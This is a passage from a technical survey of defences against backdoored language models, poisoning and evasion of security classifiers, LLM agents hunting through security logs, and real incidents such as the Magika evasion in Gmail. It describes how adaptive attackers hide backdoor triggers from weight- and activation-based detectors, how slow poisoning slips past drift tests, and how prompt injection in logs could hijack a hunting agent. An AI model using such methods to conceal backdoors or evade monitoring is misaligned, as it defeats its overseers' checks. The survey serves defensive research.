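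1. Choose one of the clean fine-tuned models as a reference, and subtract its weights from the suspect's. Call the difference ΔW.
2. For each token k in the vocabulary, run the trusted base model to find x(k), the numbers that represent the token when it reaches a given layer.
3. Calculate σ(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖, the size of the effect that the difference in weights has on the token.
4. Compare the result with the clean models by calculating z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation of σ(k) when the same calculation compares pairs of clean models.
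5. Take each token's highest z across the early layers, and report the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

The comparison in step 4 is essential because fine-tuning strongly affects some tokens in every model. Suppose "the" has a σ of 8, with a clean average of 7.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z is only 0.5. If "ledger" has a σ of 3, with a clean average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its z is 10. In one of Khilar's examples, the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. In a small test, the method found all three triggers with the comparison and none without it.

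The method identified an exact trigger token in all 14 models with ordinary backdoors. When the attacker avoided changing the earliest layers, the method still succeeded in 12 of 14. But it failed in all 16 models where the attacker placed the backdoor beyond the layers the method reads and disguised those layers. One form of disguise broke four of eight backdoors, while another left all eight fully working.

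A second adaptive attacker trained the model to keep the method's score for the trigger low. The method then failed in all eight models, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The trigger still ranked first at some layer in each model, so reporting a candidate for every layer would have revealed it. Khilar did not measure how many false leads this would produce in clean models.

The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor at all. At first, the method flagged two of six clean models because they had trained at a different speed from the comparison models. After Khilar rescaled the changes in weights to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still detected every backdoored model in that test.

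A serious limitation is that none of the models had more than about 0.5 billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The traces also indicate where to look for a backdoor but not which weights to repair. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

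### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's method, *activation-matched fine-tuning*, looks for prompts that a suspect model processes unusually. It is meant to work without knowledge of the backdoor's trigger or behaviour.

1. Choose a public model that is presumed clean, preferably a relative of the suspect.
2. Fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
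3. Give both models a wide range of new prompts, and measure how far their activations still differ on each.
4. Rank the prompts by this difference, and have a person read those at the top.

The ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger can also produce a large difference between the two models. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that were merely about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average of 518 groups of prompts, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7.

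Haselhorst and colleagues tested eight backdoored models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every model, prompts containing the real trigger scored at least 7 standard deviations above ordinary ones. However, a defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on related prompts, and the researchers had deliberately included a few of these. The method is much less useful for finding a trigger that is an arbitrary string of characters, because such a string has no related prompts. The method also doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because it only ranks prompts, and some will rank highest even in a clean model.

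In a preliminary test, an attacker trained the Harry Potter model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. In the version that hid the backdoor best, the group of prompts about Harry Potter fell from 1st place to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. This suggests that hiding a backdoor from the method makes it less reliable, though the test covered only one backdoor and one way of hiding it.

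### Detecting a trigger is different from controlling the backdoor

Activations can also reveal an attack while a model is in use. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which simple classifiers used a backdoored model's activations to predict when it would misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99. Some of these classifiers were trained on general examples that did not contain the trigger. Such a classifier might miss a backdoor designed to evade it.

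Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, examined what can be learned from such signals about the backdoor mechanism. They studied language models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, in which certain Latin-sounding phrases triggered a harmless switch from English to French or German. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in the activations that responded to the triggers, then tested each feature by removing it when the trigger was present and activating it when the trigger was absent.

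In the larger model, one feature identified the French trigger perfectly (an F1 of 1.0), but removing it did not reduce the language switch, and activating it caused a switch only 1% of the time. Removing a set of other features, in the *residual stream* that carries information from layer to layer, cut the rate of French answers to triggered prompts from 82% to 3%. Activating one such feature produced French 89% of the time without the trigger. For German, removal worked but activation did not.

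A feature that only detects the trigger can still be useful for flagging live queries, but deleting it may not remove the backdoor. To check a repair, the defender has to run the model with the trigger and see whether the backdoor behaviour has stopped.

Antoun and colleagues also trained autoencoders on text without the triggers, and some of the resulting features still responded to the triggers. However, they identified these features using prompts that contained the triggers, which an ordinary auditor would not have. The study therefore does not solve the problem of finding an unknown trigger.

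### Screening a thousand downloads

Tanveer's scanner is designed to examine downloaded models even when no clean copy is available. It tries rare and special tokens, looks for unusual activations, and checks whether any token makes the model request a dangerous action, such as starting a program. It labels each model "backdoored", "suspicious" or "clean".

In a test on 22 models, the scanner classed four of the five backdoored models as backdoored. It classed the fifth and all 17 clean models as suspicious, and none as clean. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on the same models, and some of the backdoored ones were variants of each other, so the scanner could perform worse on new models.

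Suppose an organisation downloads 1,000 models a year, 10 of which have backdoors. If the test's rates held, the scanner would class 8 models as backdoored and the other 992 as suspicious. Scanning took only 7 to 146 seconds per model in the test. But if an analyst spent half a day on each suspicious model, the reviews would take about two working years, and only two of those models would have backdoors.

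The organisation would have to treat "suspicious" as the normal result. The verdict is still slightly informative, since it lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1% to 0.2%. The remaining risk may be acceptable for a model that summarises public documents, but probably not for one that can run programs or move money.

None of the 17 clean models received a verdict of "backdoored", but with so small a sample, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 16%. At that rate, the organisation would get about 158 false verdicts along with the 8 correct ones, so only one in 20 would be correct. The analyst should therefore reproduce the dangerous output before rejecting a model or accusing its publisher.

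The scanner's verdict also depends on the kind of harm. It labeled a model only "suspicious" when Tanveer had edited it to produce a chosen output that was not an action. Comparing weights with a clean copy does not settle such cases, because harmless fine-tuning changes weights too. In one comparison, the largest anomaly was 14.1 standard deviations in a harmlessly fine-tuned model and 14.6 in a poisoned one.

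### Choosing a method

*Lethe* (2025) distinguishes backdoors with a single fixed trigger, those that need several triggers at once, and those that respond to a hidden condition such as a topic, a sentence structure or a writing style. Most of the tests above used the first kind.

| Method | Access required | Parameters of models tested | Triggers covered | False alarms | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
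| Memory scanner (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | Model files | 0.27–14 billion | Fixed strings | 0 of 13 clean models | Not tested |
| Weight-only method (Khilar) | Weights, base model and clean fine-tuned models | Up to 0.5 billion | Fixed phrases containing a word | 0 of 6 clean models after rescaling, 2 of 6 before | Found no trigger in 16 models under one attack and 8 under another |
| Three-verdict scanner (Tanveer) | Model files; clean copy optional | 1.8–8 billion in the first eight | Rare or special tokens that lead to actions | 17 of 17 clean models "suspicious", none "backdoored" | Not tested on the full scanner |
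| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | Model files and a clean related model | 7–9 billion | Best for topics and meanings | Not measured, as it gives no verdict | Hid one backdoor only by weakening it |
| Sparse autoencoders (Antoun and colleagues) | Model files and a known trigger | 1 and 8 billion | Two fixed phrases | Very few for the best features | Not tested |

A defender with only query access cannot use any of these methods as tested. A defender with the model's files could start with the memory scanner, which requires no other model, and use activation matching for important models where a topic might trigger a backdoor. The weight-only method suits small models with a known base. Passing all three tests would still be weak evidence that a model is clean if the attacker had prepared for them.

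If the organisation has already used the model, a threat hunter can also search the query log for a recovered trigger, find the accounts that sent it and check how the model responded. The search should include fragments and close variants, since these may activate the backdoor too. Some matches may come from users who typed the words by chance, so the hunter also needs to look at what each account did before and afterwards.

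## Tests of complete automated hunting systems

Besides detecting attacks, a hunting system has to collect logs, link suspicious events and decide how to respond. A full test would attack a model inside a zero-trust network and measure whether automated hunting finds the attack. No published study appears to have combined all three parts, the model attack, the zero-trust network and automated hunting. Researchers have tested one or two at a time, nearly always with attacks they staged themselves.

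### Prototypes that cover part of the idea

Arafune and colleagues' *Design and Development of Automated Threat Hunting in Industrial Control Systems* (2022) describes software that automates much of the hunting cycle on networks that control facilities such as power plants. The software compares network activity with MITRE's catalogue of attacks on industrial systems, gives the hunter a hypothesis about what is happening, and uses a classifier to predict the attacker's next move. The tests used ordinary intrusions into simulated equipment, so they did not cover evasion or poisoning.

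*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents ModelShield, a more recent system that monitors machine learning models directly. A downloaded model file can contain hidden program code as well as weights. ModelShield looks for such code by recording the model's system calls and comparing them with 195 patterns of malicious behaviour. System calls are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for instance to open a file or contact another computer. On an existing test collection, ModelShield was the only tool tested that raised no false alarms, and it missed only code that never ran or did nothing harmful during the analysis. A backdoor in the weights normally changes only the model's answers, so ModelShield would have no unusual system calls to detect.

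*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) used language-model agents to catalogue threats, not to hunt for live attacks. The agents read more than 300 scientific articles and extracted attack techniques, the weaknesses they exploit and the stages of a model's life cycle they target. The catalogue has 93 threats, of which 26 come from MITRE ATLAS, 12 from a public database of AI incidents and 55 from research papers. The team also examined 854 software repositories for known vulnerabilities. A hunter could use the catalogue as a source of hypotheses, especially since 67 of its threats come from outside ATLAS.

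There is a good argument for testing the parts of a hunting system together. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes evasion as a middle stage of a longer attack that begins with reconnaissance, and shows that simple detection techniques can stop some existing attacks before they start. A test that gives a detector only the finished adversarial example leaves out these earlier chances to detect the attack and the attacker's ways of avoiding them, such as preparing the attack on a substitute model.

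### An adaptive architecture for threat intelligence

*Adaptive AI-Driven Learning Architecture for Real Time Detection and Prevention* (Okanda and Muriithi, 2026) tests a single system against both poisoning and evasion. The system protects models that classify network traffic and files as malicious or harmless.

1. Collect network traffic, system logs and outside threat reports, and convert them to a common format.
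2. Group similar training records into clusters, and flag any record that lies unusually far from the centre of its cluster.
3. Split each record into a part that fits the data's usual patterns and a remainder, and flag records with a large remainder.
4. When the model is in use, have five neural networks vote on each input. Repeat the vote 50 times with random parts of the networks switched off, and flag the input if the answers vary too much.
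5. Remove the flagged training records, update the networks on the rest, and train them on variations of any confirmed attacks.

The experiments used CIC-IDS2017 (five days of recorded network traffic with 14 types of attack), 50,000 file records from the malware-checking service VirusTotal, and an older traffic collection, NSL-KDD. Okanda and Muriithi generated all the poisoning and evasion attacks with two standard software libraries. The poisoned records had wrong labels, slightly altered features or a trigger made of three features. For the evasion attacks, they used three well-known methods.

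The study compared the system with three others. The first was a static detector that learned what clean data looks like and never updated. The second was trained on adversarial examples and retrained weekly. The third was a group of five random forests (collections of decision trees) that did not update. The table compares the study's headline claims with its detailed results.

| Headline claim | Detailed results |
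|---|---|
| Detects 89.1% of poisoning attacks | 89.1%, against 57.4% to 67.5% for the other systems |
| 43.7% higher evasion-detection accuracy than static detectors | 87.4% against 48.8%, which is 38.6 percentage points or 79% higher |
| 37.5% fewer false positives | 3.8% against 7.5% to 9.4%, which is 49% to 60% fewer |
| Latency under 5 milliseconds | 4.9 under normal load, 5.2 with half the inputs poisoned, 7.8 at peak load |

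The second and third claims do not follow from the detailed results, although those results are at least as favourable to the system. The 87.4% is the share of adversarial examples that the system classified correctly, not a detection rate, because a system can classify an altered input correctly without detecting the alteration. A threat hunter would learn more from the check in step 4, which caught 42% of evasion attempts with a false positive rate of 3%.

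Okanda and Muriithi do not describe any of their attacks as adaptive. This matters because the system relies partly on gradient masking, and better attacks have defeated such defences before. The 87.4% could therefore fall sharply against an attacker who knew about the masking.

The argument for the vote is also weaker than it seems. If an attacker can fool each network with probability p, Okanda and Muriithi put the chance of fooling all five at p⁵, which is about 3% when p is 0.5. But the attacker needs to fool only three of the five to win the vote, and the chance of fooling at least three is 50% when p is 0.5. Both calculations assume that the networks fail independently, whereas an input that fools one network often fools others like it.

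In the peak-load test, the system received 1,000 records a second and processed 128 of them. An organisation with that much traffic would need about eight copies of the system to keep up. Okanda and Muriithi tested only a set of filters attached to a model that keeps learning. They did not test a zero-trust network, and they leave threat hunting to future work.

### Language-model agents that search security logs

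Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test automated hunting, or parts of it, by having language models investigate security logs. They all concern intrusions into ordinary computers and networks. An agent's score depends heavily on how much of the hunter's work the benchmark requires it to do.

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026), mentioned earlier, tests whether agents can find malicious events in raw Windows logs without hints. Each agent had to write its own database queries to search 75,000 to 135,000 records. The best of the five models, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly identified an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. None of the models met the passing standard, which was to find at least half the events for every type of attacker tactic.

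Several facts limit what we can conclude from this failure. Newer models have since come out, and Simbian, the company promoting the benchmark, sells its own threat-hunting agents. The benchmark's answer key also comes from existing detection rules, so software that only ran those rules might score very well, although hunting is supposed to find attacks that no rule has caught.

Agents do much better when someone asks them specific questions. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents on 31 competition questions about two incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The agents could search the logs and received hints after wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points. However, the competition has been public since 2017, and the same model earned 50.0% from the questions alone, so it may have memorised some of the answers.

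Memorisation can't explain all the high scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 88.4% with the logs and 14.6% without them, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 92.1% and 18.4%. These agents evidently found most of their answers by investigating. But for 23 of the 31 questions, they also received the answers to earlier ones, so part of the investigation had already been done for them. In *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), where each question also starts from a known piece of evidence, the best model at the time scored 0.606 out of 1.

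Spending more on an investigation did not reliably improve it. When Kassianik and colleagues doubled the budget of DeepSeek v4 Flash, its investigation score rose only from 73.0% to 73.9%. On hacking challenges, raising the model's budget from $0.80 to $2.10 per attempt increased its success rate from 76% to 86%. If this difference holds more widely, attackers will gain more than defenders from cheaper computing. But the comparison covers only two benchmarks, and some other models did investigate better with a larger budget.

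The software around a model can matter more than the model. Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow* (2026) describes a test of the alert-investigation system built by Eilertsen and colleagues. Four language models identified none of the malicious cases when they saw only an alert and a summary of the logs, but identified 93% on average when they worked inside the full system. The test covered only one attack scenario. The model that caught every malicious case also labelled every harmless one "uncertain", so an analyst would still have had to check them all.

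Language models also tend to flag harmless activity as attacks. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on recorded activity from a large public dataset, split into 400-line pieces. In the main task, separating attacks from false alarms, every model caught all five attacks, but the share of harmless pieces flagged ranged from 8% for GPT-5 to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models often flagged pieces because of odd file names or a high volume of activity.

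Even an 8% false-alarm rate is a serious problem for continuous monitoring. The harmless recordings covered only 400 seconds of activity, and GPT-5 flagged 12 pieces of them, or one every 33 seconds. At that rate, a single computer would produce more than 100 false alarms an hour. Anand and colleagues chose half of these recordings because another detector had wrongly flagged them, so ordinary activity might cause fewer false alarms. They also designed the task for investigating existing alerts, which is a more realistic use for models with this error rate.

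A model can have the relevant records and still misinterpret them. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models preselected evidence and tested whether they could tell how far each attack had progressed. A request for a password file in a web server's log shows only an attempted attack. If other logs show that the server ran the attacker's command and sent back a list of accounts, the attack has succeeded. Responders need this distinction because a failed attempt may need only a blocked account, while a successful attack calls for a full investigation. The models chose from four answers, including "not enough evidence", so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The best model was right 44% of the time, and some correct answers rested on faulty reasoning.

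### Why test scores can mislead

Researchers have long known that security benchmarks have faults. Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding new kinds of attack. They also pointed out that errors have unusually serious consequences in intrusion detection, that good public data is scarce, and that real network traffic varies far more than most laboratory data. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2022), Arp, Quiring and colleagues checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common mistakes and found at least three in every paper.

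Some of the mistakes are in the datasets. Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen re-examined CIC-IDS2017 in 2021 and found errors in how its creators had generated, processed and labelled the traffic. Their corrections changed more than a fifth of the records. NSL-KDD is a cleaned-up version of a 1999 dataset from a simulated network. A detector can score well on such data by learning quirks of the simulation that no real attacker would reproduce.

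*Leakage* occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during training. One network attack can generate thousands of nearly identical records, so a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. The model then only has to recognise near-copies of records it was trained on. Splitting the data by date avoids much of this leakage and is closer to real use, in which a detector trained on last month's attacks has to find this month's.

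Okanda and Muriithi report a CIC-IDS2017 training set of 2,830,743 records, which is the usual figure for the size of the entire dataset, and another 1.2 million records for validation and testing. If the additional records also came from CIC-IDS2017, the system may have been tested on records it was trained on.

Test data also tends to contain far more attacks than real data does. Okanda and Muriithi report that a training record flagged by both of their poisoning checks has a 94.7% chance of being poisoned. That figure depends on how much poison the test data contained. Suppose half the records were poisoned, as in one of their load tests. The odds before the checks are then 1 to 1, and the odds afterwards are

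0.947 / 0.053 ≈ 18 to 1

so a double flag multiplies the odds by about 18. If only one record in 1,000 is poisoned, the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to about 18 to 999. The chance that a flagged record is poisoned is then about 1.8%, even though the checks work exactly as well as before.

Benchmarks for language-model agents have a similar problem. Every excerpt in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues comes from an attack, so it does not measure how often a model would mistake harmless activity for an attack. The benchmark is meant for use after detection, and its scores do not apply to hunting.

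### Ordinary change and slow poisoning

A hunting system has to keep learning because normal activity changes as customers send new kinds of files and staff install new software, and because attackers develop new malware. This gradual change in data is called *drift*, and it can look like an attack. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports that AI-related alerts in security operations centres rose by 685% between February and June 2026, and that 94.1% of them were noise.

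The opposite mistake is to take an attack for ordinary change. The system built by Okanda and Muriithi looks for drift with the *Page–Hinkley test*, which adds up increases in a model's error rate until they pass a threshold. In a simplified form, each day contributes

today's error rate − usual error rate − tolerance

Suppose the usual error rate is 5%, the tolerance is 1 percentage point and the threshold is 20 points. A software company releases a harmless product that the malware detector has never seen, and the error rate jumps to 15%. Each day adds 15 − 5 − 1 = 9 points, so the total passes the threshold on the third day and the test raises a false alarm. If an attacker instead poisons the training data slowly and holds the error rate at 5.8%, each day adds 5.8 − 5 − 1 = −0.2 points, so the total never reaches the threshold and the test misses the attack.

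Retraining after an alarm can make matters worse. When the Page–Hinkley total passes the threshold, the system retrains on recent data. *Enabling AutoML for Zero-Touch Network Security* (2025) likewise recommends updating or retraining a model after a change in the data as a defence against evasion. This makes sense if attackers have changed their inputs and the new training examples are correctly labelled, but if poisoned data caused the change, retraining on it completes the attack. Automated malware pipelines are especially exposed because they label many new files automatically.

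A drift test measures how much the data has changed but not why. To find the cause, a hunter needs the kind of records a zero-trust network keeps. New files from hundreds of unrelated customers, all starting on the day of a product release, are probably harmless. A similar change deserves investigation if it comes from a few recently opened accounts or affects only one malware family. The worked hunt for altered labels relied on this kind of evidence, which will be less clear when an attacker uses stolen credentials. Tomonaga (2026), in *Graph-Aware LLM for Windows Logons with a Closed-Loop Guarded Detection Agent*, notes that attackers who abuse legitimate logins leave few traces, while a Windows network can generate millions of noisy events a day.

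### Attacks on the hunting system

A hunting system that learns from logs and threat reports is itself open to poisoning, since attackers can influence both. Okanda and Muriithi acknowledge that a compromised threat feed could teach their system the attacker's patterns, which they call second-order poisoning. Their system's flagging threshold is also open to influence, because the system recalculates it from the records it accepts:

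threshold = average distance from the cluster's centre + 3 × standard deviation

If the average distance is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, the threshold is 1.6. Suppose an attacker's records at a distance of 1.5 come to make up a fifth of the accepted data. The average rises to 1.1 and the standard deviation to about 0.27, so the new threshold is about 1.9. A record at 1.8, which the system would have flagged at the start, now passes as normal.

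Language-model agents may be open to prompt injection because the logs they read contain text that outsiders wrote, such as file names and web requests. A hijacked agent might overlook the attacker's events or attribute the attack to an innocent account. Anand and colleagues state that their benchmark does not include attacks designed to evade language models, so its detection rates are for attackers who did not try to evade the model.

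If a hunting system blocks accounts or deletes training data automatically, an attacker who can make harmless activity look malicious can use it to lock out customers or remove good examples. Zero-trust rules can limit the damage by letting the hunting software read logs but not change them, and by requiring separate approval for each serious action.

One safeguard against slow poisoning is a frozen reference model, a copy of the detector that stops learning when the defender trusts the data. In the threshold example, the frozen copy would still use 1.6 and would flag the record at 1.8 that the updated system accepts. Small weekly changes that seem harmless add up when the comparison is always with the same model. The two models' results will also differ on legitimate new files, more often as the frozen copy ages, so a difference is only a reason to look more closely. The defender eventually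 has to replace the frozen copy, and any poison still unnoticed by then will become part of the new reference.

Separate data sources make it harder for an attacker to control everything the system learns. Okanda and Muriithi recommend checking threat reports against several providers, rating the providers' reliability and auditing the feeds regularly. Cross-checking helps only if the sources are independent, because two threat feeds that copy the same public list will match even when the list is wrong. A hunter could also compare different kinds of record, for example by checking a reported change in customers' files against the enforcement point's log of who uploaded them.

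Human review can catch mistakes that the software repeats, but people can check only a tiny share of what it flags. In Okanda and Muriithi's tests, 100 records arrive each second under normal load. If the system sent every uncertain input to an analyst, a 3% false positive rate would produce about 259,000 harmless cases a day. Okanda and Muriithi therefore stress human oversight for high-stakes decisions, such as cutting off part of a network or revoking someone's access. Analysts could also approve each retraining, each change of threshold and each new reference model. These changes are much rarer than alerts, and a mistake in any of them affects every later decision.

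## Evidence from deployed systems, incidents and practitioners

Researchers staged nearly all the attacks in the tests described above, so the results depend on how well they guessed what real attackers do. Deployed systems show how a weakness in one model affects the product around it, and incident records show what people have tried. Both kinds of evidence are scarce, partly because companies seldom open their systems to outside researchers.

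### How malware could reach the wrong scanner in Gmail

Gmail scans attachments for malware, but running its most advanced scanners on every file would be too slow and expensive. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gmail divides the work.

1. A fast scan looks for signatures of known malware.
2. A classifier called Magika, together with some simpler checks, identifies the file's type.
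3. A scanner that specialises in that type, such as PDF documents or Windows programs, examines the file.

Magika identifies a file's type but doesn't determine whether the file is malicious. A scanner built for Windows programs may not recognise malware in a PDF, so an attacker who makes Magika misidentify a file's type can avoid the scanner most likely to detect the malware.

Google reported that the Magika classifier identified file types 12% better than the earlier rules and let specialised document scanners examine 11% more files. Magika's developers had stated that they did not design it to withstand adversarial examples. Google had also published the model's weights, and Gmail ran the same version, so anyone could mount a white-box attack.

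Nasr and colleagues tested Magika on 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 types it could recognise. When the altered files didn't have to open, changing 5 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time. They then tested seven common formats and required the altered files to keep working. Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika 90% of the time, and larger changes fooled it every time. Such small changes work partly because Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, whatever its size.

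These percentages are for Magika alone. With Gmail's permission, Nasr and colleagues tested the whole pipeline by sending an altered malicious PDF to a second account of their own, and it arrived. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners did not recognise. They also had to get around Gmail's other file-type checks, which left the PDF in a form that some computers might not open. The test shows that a malicious file could get through, but one file cannot give a success rate.

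### What Gmail's new defence changed

Nasr and colleagues then looked for a way to protect a private version of Magika from attackers who had only the public one. Such attackers can still use substitute models.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Retrain the private model from a different random start | With one substitute, changing 10 bytes worked 35% of the time; more substitutes brought success close to the white-box rate |
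| Read different, secret parts of each file | Success rose above 90% when the attacker trained enough substitutes |
| Train on adversarial examples | Failed once the attacker changed more bytes than the training had covered; accuracy on ordinary files fell from 99% to 97% with 10-byte changes and below 90% with 15 |
| Make the public and private models respond differently to small changes | Helped at first, but more substitutes overcame it |
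| Scramble the input with a secret key | Changing 50 bytes worked 20% of the time, even with 512 substitutes |

Google put the last of these methods into production. Before the model reads a file, the software applies one round of AES, a standard encryption method, to each 16-byte block, which adds less than a microsecond per file. Changing one byte then alters other bytes in the block in ways an attacker can't predict without the key. The model can still learn from the scrambled files because the same block always produces the same result. Nasr and colleagues suspect that the method works here because file types have very different patterns, and that it might reduce accuracy too much on harder tasks.

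The fall from 90% with 13 bytes to 20% with 50 bytes overstates the effect of the scrambling, because the first attacker had Gmail's exact model and the second had only substitutes. Part of the improvement comes from keeping the production model secret, as the 35% for simple retraining shows. An attacker who obtained the model and its key could still succeed. Nasr and colleagues also found that querying the protected model directly worked better than relying on substitutes, but a stateful detector could detect those queries.

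### Why the whole pipeline needs testing

Suppose that the PDF scanner catches 99% of malicious PDFs and the other scanners catch 5% of them. If an attacker can misroute 90% of files, the share that Gmail catches is

0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 5% = 14.4%

If the attacker can misroute only 20%, the share detected is about 80%. A test of the PDF scanner alone would give 99% in both cases. A test of Magika alone would make the system look weaker than it is, because it would leave out the checks that made the real attack harder. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier research on phishing detectors had also tested individual neural networks rather than the complete detector.

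Gmail has several ways to identify a file's type, so a defender could hunt for similar attacks by logging each tool's result and searching for files where the results differ. Some of these files will be harmless. The defender could run all of them, along with a random sample of the other files, through every scanner after delivery, when speed matters less.

### How phishing pages evade a production detector

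Phishing pages imitate real websites to steal passwords and other information. They appear too quickly for fixed lists of known phishing addresses to keep up, so some security companies now use models that check whether a page looks like a well-known brand's (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023, *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*). In the laboratory, researchers often defeat such models by using the model's gradients to choose changes to the page.

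In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) argue that real attackers rarely use gradients to craft attacks, because simpler tricks take less effort and still work. The team, which included staff from Meta and Norton, searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. They found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

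Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company's working phishing detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages on the *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* website. The attackers had used low-effort tactics that security experts have known about for decades. *Do Attackers Use Algorithms to Evade ML?* (Anderson and Roundy, 2023) later presented 11 such tactics, which a threat hunter could turn into hypotheses.

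This sample contains only pages that the detector found doubtful, but Biggio and colleagues expect a competent attacker to aim for a score well past the threshold. The detector would confidently classify such a page as legitimate, so the experts would never see it. The data is therefore good evidence that old tricks still work, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses new ones. Apruzzese and colleagues write that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)", and call for forensic methods that could recognise adversarial examples.

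In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution. The third-place team needed 608 and was the first to submit. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who values time might prefer the third-place team's approach, but researchers usually measure an attack's efficiency by its number of queries. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three reported a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

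Real systems may also give an attacker little useful feedback. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the upper ones block attacks that rely on volume, including repeated queries. Few events reach the bottom layer, where deep learning is most useful. The verdict combines several layers and arrives after a delay, so a spammer may not know which change affected it, or even that a model was involved.

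More recent work repeats the conclusion without adding much evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) states that no real attacker is known to have used gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim instead of reporting a new search.

### When gradients are the easier route

Nasr and colleagues accept that very few such attacks are known, and that adversarial examples are seldom the easiest way for attackers to reach their goals. They present Gmail as an exception. Hiding malware from a specialised scanner normally takes laborious work on the malware itself, but fooling Magika took a standard method and a model that anyone could download.

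The two positions are compatible because both assume that attackers choose the easiest method that works. Gmail's design made gradients easy to obtain by placing a small public model in front of resource-intensive private scanners. Other companies that build on open models may have done the same. The experiment shows only what an attacker could have done, and Nasr and colleagues do not report whether anyone searched Gmail's records for earlier use of the weakness. They also measure difficulty in bytes, which they admit does not capture an attacker's real effort.

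Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. On that view, a detector that fails against adaptive attacks may still be worth including in a system, provided nobody takes a lack of alerts as proof of safety.

### Mutant files on VirusTotal

Poisoning has left even fewer public records than evasion. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue labels each case study an "exercise" or an "incident". The first two are exercises in which researchers at Palo Alto Networks tested ways to evade detectors like their own company's. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real cases, drawn mainly from ATLAS, and points out that academics carried out some of them without malice, so it is unclear who would mount the same attacks for gain.

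The third case study is an incident in which researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). They traced the rise to many samples submitted to VirusTotal within a short time. The text strings in the samples were equivalent, and the code was 74% to 98% similar. All the samples had the same compile time, which is when the source code was turned into a program. The researchers concluded that someone had used a tool to generate variants of one original file.

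According to *added VirusTotal case-study*, the 2020 update that added the VirusTotal case to MITRE's collection, several security vendors began to classify the variants as ransomware even though most of them would not run. A model trained on those labels would have learned partly from broken files.

According to the update, the samples poisoned the data that models use to identify this family, but neither account measures the effect on any model. MITRE lists the attacker as unknown, so the motive is also uncertain. The incident is good evidence that outsiders can put bad examples into shared malware data, but it provides little evidence of how much harm they can do.

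Like the hunter in the worked example of altered labels, the McAfee researchers started from an unusual count for one malware family. The attacker made the search easy by uploading everything at once and leaving the same compile time in every file. An attacker who spread the uploads over a year and varied the compile times might have escaped notice.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts models and datasets that other people publish and download. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reports that an intruder used a malicious dataset to exploit weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and run code on one of the company's machines. From there, the intruder stole credentials and moved into several internal computer clusters over a weekend.

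This attack used a malicious dataset to carry out a conventional break-in, not to poison a model. The damage began when ordinary software opened the dataset, so no model had to learn from it. A filter for suspicious training examples would not have been designed to detect this kind of attack.

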